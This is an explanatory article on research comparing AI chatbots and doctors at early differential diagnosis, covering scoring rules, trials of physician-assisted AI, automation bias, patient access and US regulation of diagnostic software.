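### The four studies side by side

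| | Mass General Brigham | Emergency records | AMIE | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues | Mwaniki and colleagues |
| Cases | 29 public teaching cases | 76 real patients, all later admitted | 98 real patients with urgent but non-emergency complaints | 507 cases written by nurses |
| Information before the first list | History and physical examination | Nurse's triage record | Text chat with the patient | Nurse's written description |
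| Form of the answer | Every condition that "cannot be excluded", probably chosen from options | Up to five diagnoses | Ranked list, first seven counted | Written advice |
| Scoring rule | Exact match with an answer key, or partial credit | Right diagnosis or something very close on the list | The same rule, plus ratings of quality | Ratings from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects |
| Models and settings | 21 general models, with search and optional reasoning off | o1 and GPT-4o with standard prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on and special prompts for interviewing | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and MedGemma |
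| Human comparison | None | Two internal medicine doctors with the same records | The clinicians who saw the patients, with more information | 51 mostly inexperienced doctors |

Each of the three studies with a human comparison used at least one model from the Mass General Brigham study: o1 and GPT-4o in the emergency study, Gemini 2.5 Pro in AMIE and DeepSeek R1 in Kenya. This rules out the popular explanation that the results differ because models improved between studies. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) said that earlier models had faltered at differential diagnosis and quoted an outside doctor on "how much things have improved". Models have improved a great deal, but o1 came out in December 2024, and several of the models that failed the Mass General Brigham test were newer.

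The emergency study and the Mass General Brigham study even agree about which models are better, since o1 beat GPT-4o in both.

The amount of information doesn't explain the contrast either. At triage, o1 had less information than the models had for the Manual's first question, which comes after a full physical examination.

### One patient with chest pain, marked under both rules

An invented case shows how much the rule matters. A 58-year-old man has had a burning pain behind his breastbone since dinner. A question in the style of the Manual lists ten conditions, and the answer key keeps six of them as possible diagnoses: a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta (the body's main artery), inflammation around the heart, acid reflux and a strained muscle. The first three could kill him quickly, but he turns out to have acid reflux.

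| List | Exact match with the key | Right illness on a list of up to five | Deadly conditions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux, heart attack, clot, inflammation, strained muscle | Fail | Pass | Torn aorta |
| Heart attack, clot, torn aorta, inflammation, strained muscle | Fail | Fail | None |
| Reflux only | Fail | Pass | All three |
| All six conditions on the key | Pass | Too long to submit | None |

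The first list fails the Mass General Brigham rule because it omits one condition, but passes the *Science* rule because it includes reflux. A model that wrote such a list for every patient would have a 100% failure rate in one study and a 100% success rate in the other.

Panthagani expects a careful emergency doctor to write a list like the second, which covers every deadly condition but fails both tests. The third list passes the *Science* rule, though practising medicine that way would be dangerous.

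The five-item limit is another difference. A list of five diagnoses can't match an answer key with six or more correct conditions, so the *Science* team's doctors would have failed every such question if they had written their usual five.

A list that exactly matches the key must include the patient's actual illness, as long as the key does. With an 80% failure rate, anywhere from 20% to 100% of the lists could therefore include the illness. o1's 67% at triage is well within that range.

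### Which disagreements remain?

Models can often make a useful early list, if "useful" means that the right illness is on it. The studies appear to contradict each other on this point because they use different scoring rules. The emergency study also weakens the claim that doctors are better than models when information is scarce, though only two doctors took part.

The evidence is mixed on whether models handle uncertainty as well as experienced doctors. On script concordance tests, in which test-takers judge how much one new fact should change a diagnosis, the best models still scored below senior residents and attending physicians. A model can often name the right illness and still misjudge how likely it is. The emergency study's scoring rule would hardly detect that weakness, because it gave full credit if the right illness appeared anywhere on the list of five, however confident the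 model was in the other four.

Both Boston teams worry about unnecessary tests. Succi was concerned that a bad early list of diagnoses leads a doctor to order too many, and Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest testing that could do more harm than good. The AMIE results fit this concern, because the raters preferred the clinicians' plans on cost and practicality. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE kept its lists broad because it knew less about the patients. That would be sensible, but it could also lead to unnecessary tests.

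The biggest gap in the evidence is still how often AI and doctors leave deadly conditions off their lists of possible diagnoses. Of the experiments described here, only the one with 18 virtual cases counted these omissions directly, and it found no clear difference between o1-preview and doctors. The *Science* team could count them in the emergency cases if experts first agreed on which dangerous conditions each triage record did not rule out. That would be much more informative than comparing again how often the list included the final diagnosis.

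The study has no human baseline, but one would be fairly easy to add. Researchers could give the 29 early questions to a few dozen doctors, including emergency physicians and general practitioners, and have the answers marked by people who don't know whether a doctor or a model wrote them. The Kenyan doctors took about 10 to 15 minutes per case, so each participant would need about five to seven hours. If the doctors failed 30% of the questions, Rao and colleagues would have strong evidence that the models are worse at this task, but if they failed 80%, readers could conclude very little about AI from the study's best-known number.

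## Does the evidence support the call for physician supervision?

There is good evidence against letting general-purpose chatbots make medical decisions alone, but much less evidence that a doctor's review makes their advice safe. In several trials, doctors who could consult a model scored lower than the model did by itself.

### What the researchers ask for

Rao and colleagues oppose unsupervised use of LLMs in decisions that reach patients. They think the models' most responsible role for now is "targeted, clinician-supervised use in low-uncertainty tasks". By this wording, a doctor has to check the output and the task has to involve little uncertainty, so supervision alone would not justify asking a chatbot for an early differential diagnosis, which is one of the most uncertain tasks in medicine.

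Press coverage described a looser restriction. TechTarget reported that the models should not suggest tests or diagnoses without a doctor's oversight, which implies that they may do so when a doctor oversees them. Succi told Medical Economics that doctors who use AI for differential diagnosis have to be "especially critical", but did not say they should stop using it.

Succi sorts tasks by how much harm a mistake could do. He is comfortable with AI for paperwork such as visit notes and billing, because when that goes wrong "a patient does not suffer". He wants far more scrutiny of decision support, replies to patients' messages, lab orders, prescription renewals and anything involving psychiatric drugs.

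Renewing a blood thinner may involve little uncertainty, but a wrong dose could kill the patient. A visit note that leaves out an allergy can also hurt a patient later, so the low-risk tasks are not as harmless as Succi suggests. The study didn't test the chatbots on any of this paperwork, so the advice to use AI for it rests on Succi's judgment, not the 29 cases.

Medical Economics also asked how to stop review from becoming a formality after a long day. Succi answered, "I don't know that you can ensure it never happens." He compared it to signing off on notes by nurse practitioners and residents, which some doctors read closely and others don't. He thinks it depends on how much liability a doctor is willing to accept. He also suggested that AI tools should explain their output, which might make checking less tiring.

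### Two claims that need separate evidence

The call for supervision makes two claims, that models are unsafe alone and that a doctor's review makes them safe. The study provides only indirect evidence about the first, because it involved no patients and did not measure harm. No doctor used or corrected a model's answers before the students marked them, so the study provides no evidence about review.

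Testing physician review would require at least three groups working on the same cases: doctors alone, a model alone, and doctors checking the model. Without the model-only group, researchers can find out whether AI helps doctors but not whether doctors make AI safer. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues for testing doctors and AI together, because what matters in the clinic is whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it. That is the right comparison for a hospital buying a tool, but it can't show whether a chatbot needs a supervisor.

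### What happens when the public uses chatbots alone

The strongest evidence about unsupervised use comes from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues with members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

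The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in under 35%. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and people often didn't name one even when it had come up.

Some of the loss came from incomplete descriptions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, people started with only part of the necessary information, and seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. The rest came at the end, when people left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Choosing was hard because the models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were correct.

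The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. It was also more likely to name the serious ones.

The results on urgency support Rao and colleagues more directly. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. In one extreme case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

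The participants only imagined being ill. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. But the trial suggests that a better differential diagnosis would not be enough to make a chatbot safe for patients, because a model can't account for a symptom that nobody mentions.

Evidence on newer health products is also worrying. In one study, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Apps that read photographs have similar problems. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarises a test of ten consumer skin cancer apps on photographs from 193 patients. The apps detected between 42.2% and 96.4% of cancerous or precancerous lesions, and none both detected at least 90% of these and correctly classified at least 80% of harmless ones. These apps are not chatbots, but people use them in much the same way.

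Google's AMIE did much better with real patients, but Google had designed it for interviewing and the clinic had screened out emergencies. The result is a good reason to judge each product separately, but weak support for using an ordinary chatbot alone. Many people do that; OpenAI says more than 40 million consult ChatGPT about health every day, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

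### Do doctors do better with a model's help?

In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. The doctors diagnosed written cases with their usual references, and half could also use the model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

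Later trials have been more positive. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) adapted a general LLM to work with clinicians and varied whether the clinician or the LLM assessed the case first. Clinicians scored higher with either version than with ordinary resources, and the two versions' scores were within three points of each other.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Those in the AI group wrote their own answers, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then change their answers. The right diagnosis was among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI.

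*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a setting closer to a real visit. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. One researcher works for the company that makes it.

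| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | About 16 points above the doctors |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not compared |

The model-only result for Goh's trial and all the figures for Everett's come from Bentegeac and colleagues. The trials scored answers differently, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

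Part of the improvement may come from weak comparison groups. In the nephrology and Spanish trials, the doctors without AI had no other reference to consult, whereas Goh's doctors could use their usual ones. A textbook or search engine might have produced some of the same improvement.

Training may matter too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course in using AI. They scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one.

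A list of possible diagnoses does not always help doctors much. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who received such a list from an LLM were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI, and the difference was not significant. This matters for Rao and colleagues' proposal because a supervising doctor would be checking such a list.

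The results in the last column of the table count against supervision. In all three trials with a model-only result, doctors using the model answered written cases less accurately than the model alone. But at least one study found no such gap. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a Stanford-led team found that doctors using a chatbot matched the chatbot's performance on difficult questions about management.

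### A trial with real patients

The largest trial in this group took place in Kenya and measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Half of the officers worked with an LLM that checked their notes during the visit and showed a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful.

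Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for the uneven spread of patients across clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the LLM. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed no clear benefit. They found no sign that the LLM had harmed anyone, but cautioned that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

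The officers' written work did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the LLM group.

Here the AI was checking the clinician, which reverses the arrangement Rao and colleagues have in mind. But the officers still had the final say, and they often used it badly. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's red-alert outputs and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of these cases, and the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

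### When the advice is wrong

A supervisor's main job is to catch mistakes, so the most relevant experiments are ones where researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny is called automation bias.

Forty-four doctors in Pakistan took part in one such trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

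Doctors with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected scores only in the three altered cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

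An experiment with mammograms produced an even bigger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't predict everyday error rates, but they show that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong ratings.

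Clinicians were accepting computer errors in the care of real patients before chatbots existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

One result from the nephrology trial seems to contradict all this, but it is weak evidence of how well the doctors resisted bad advice. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. Judging by the trial's percentages, though, the 69 were all the initially correct answers in the AI group, including those for which GPT-5 was also right.

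Doctors may also overestimate how well they resist an LLM's influence. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany typically said they worked out their own ideas before consulting an LLM. One said it inspired them but didn't persuade them. Thinking first seems sensible, but interviews can't show how well it works.

Succi's suggestion that AI tools should explain themselves has mixed support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In the radiology experiment, the format of the advice made a large difference, so some explanations may work much better than others.

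The same review reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. This is a good argument for Rao and colleagues' second condition. A doctor can compare a visit note with a conversation that just ended, but can't easily verify that a list of possible diagnoses is complete. Doctors' checks are probably least effective on these lists, which Rao and colleagues found the models were worst at producing.

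### Shared mistakes

Review works best when the doctor and the model make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of blood clots independently, both will miss only 4%, but if they miss the same 20%, the doctor won't catch any of the clots the model missed.

According to Seugling's summary, a late-2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's errors in reasoning add to a chatbot's rather than cancelling them out.

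The Spanish trial shows how this could happen. Cusacovich and colleagues looked at consultations in which the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion still made a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so doctors and the assistant often made the same mistake independently. Among doctors who could see it, the figure was 55.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction that over-reliance would produce.

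The assistant also worked only from the conversation. If a doctor forgot to ask a breathless patient about recent surgery, the assistant would lack that information too, and its list might reassure the doctor that a clot was unlikely. A chatbot that relies on a doctor's summary has the same problem.

Models may also share doctors' cognitive biases. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study in *NEJM AI* that found such biases in several models' clinical recommendations, many of them stronger than in practising doctors.

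### Could review make a good model worse?

Whether review raises accuracy depends on how often the reviewer corrects a wrong answer and how often they overturn a right one. Suppose a doctor corrects half of a model's wrong answers and replaces one in ten of its right answers with a wrong one. These are invented rates, but they show how the balance changes as models improve:

| Model's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review |
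|---|---|
| 60% | 74% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 95% | 88% |

At these rates, physician review improves results until the model is about 83% accurate and makes them worse above that, because a more accurate model leaves physicians fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change.

Doctors also fail to use good advice. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, but the doctor's final answer was right in only 85 of them. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that difficulty recognising a correct suggestion may be a bigger obstacle than the model's errors.

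The Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed giving AI more independence. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises his team's study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, but seeing its readings did not improve their performance on average, because they gave those readings too little weight. Rajpurkar therefore suggests letting AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

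This policy conflicts with the call for supervision, but it may be better for a narrow task such as reading X-rays. It depends on the AI being confident only when it is right, which is a risky assumption for chatbots because AMIE's confidence rose during conversations even when its list of diagnoses was wrong.

The table also gives every mistake the same weight, although some do more harm than others. A doctor who spots one missed clot may prevent more harm than they cause by overturning several correct diagnoses of minor illnesses. The trials above mostly measured whether the right diagnosis was on the list, so they can't show whether review prevents the worst outcomes.

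### Patients who have no doctor to ask

Telling people to use AI only under a doctor's supervision assumes that they have a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Access is a problem in richer countries too. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* arguing that patients' growing reliance on chatbots is a sign of failing access to care, not simply a preference for the technology.

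For someone who can't see a doctor, the realistic alternatives to a chatbot are a search engine, a relative or nothing, so a chatbot could be worse than a doctor and still be worth using. This is a serious objection to requiring physician supervision in every case, but it depends on evidence that chatbots do better than those alternatives. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group did at least as well without a chatbot.

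The American Medical Association holds that patients should use AI to complement their doctors' advice, not replace it, as its chief executive says in *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots*. That is reasonable advice for people with a doctor, but it means that much of the review happens after the patient has read the chatbot's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points out that if the patient believes a wrong answer, the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as find the real problem.

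### Liability and accountability

Another argument for supervision is that someone has to be accountable for mistakes. Succi told Healthcare Innovation that regulation and liability would remain unsolved even if the models were excellent at every stage. He compared medicine to aviation, saying that planes can essentially fly themselves but he still wouldn't board one without a pilot.

Accountability is a good reason to involve a doctor, but it doesn't make the doctor's checks effective. Making a tired doctor liable for a chatbot's mistakes might encourage closer reading, or it might only determine whom patients can sue. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) notes that automation bias can't be reliably removed and that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make it more likely. This is part of its argument for compensating patients harmed through medical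 AI without requiring them to prove fault.

Supervision also depends on skills that AI may weaken. Succi told Healthcare Innovation that he worries about "de-skilling", in which even experienced doctors lose abilities after months of relying on AI. If he is right, a doctor who uses AI for most differential diagnoses will become worse at checking them.

The strongest argument against letting models work alone is that hardly anyone has tested this on patients. The trials in which models beat doctors used tidy written cases, and Bentegeac and colleagues say that such cases can't justify replacing doctors. They cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine. It found that the models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

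Better evidence will be expensive. A simulation after the Kenyan trial suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths. Until someone runs trials of that size, keeping a doctor involved is a sensible precaution, but hospitals should measure how many errors the doctor catches.

### What US rules require

US law already considers whether a professional can check diagnostic software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the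 software.

The exemption doesn't cover software that gives a diagnosis directly to patients, or a model that reads a chest X-ray. But software counts as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, and regulators judge that intent largely from the maker's claims. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside the device rules if its maker doesn't promote it for diagnosis, even though many people use chatbots that way.

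The Act requires that a professional be able to review the reasons for the software's output, but it doesn't require evidence that professionals do so or that they catch the software's mistakes.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has more specific guidance for the annual wellness visit, which its administrators updated on 25 November 2026, Seugling reports. AI may carry out the health risk assessment, collect histories from the record, reconcile medication lists, give a depression screen and draft a prevention plan, and the clinician reviews each one. Medicare does not currently accept AI for the cognitive assessment or for routine measurements such as blood pressure, and a clinician must still conduct the visit. Most of the permitted tasks resemble the low-risk work that Succi favours, but the depression screen does not, because overlooking a suicidal patient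 could be fatal.
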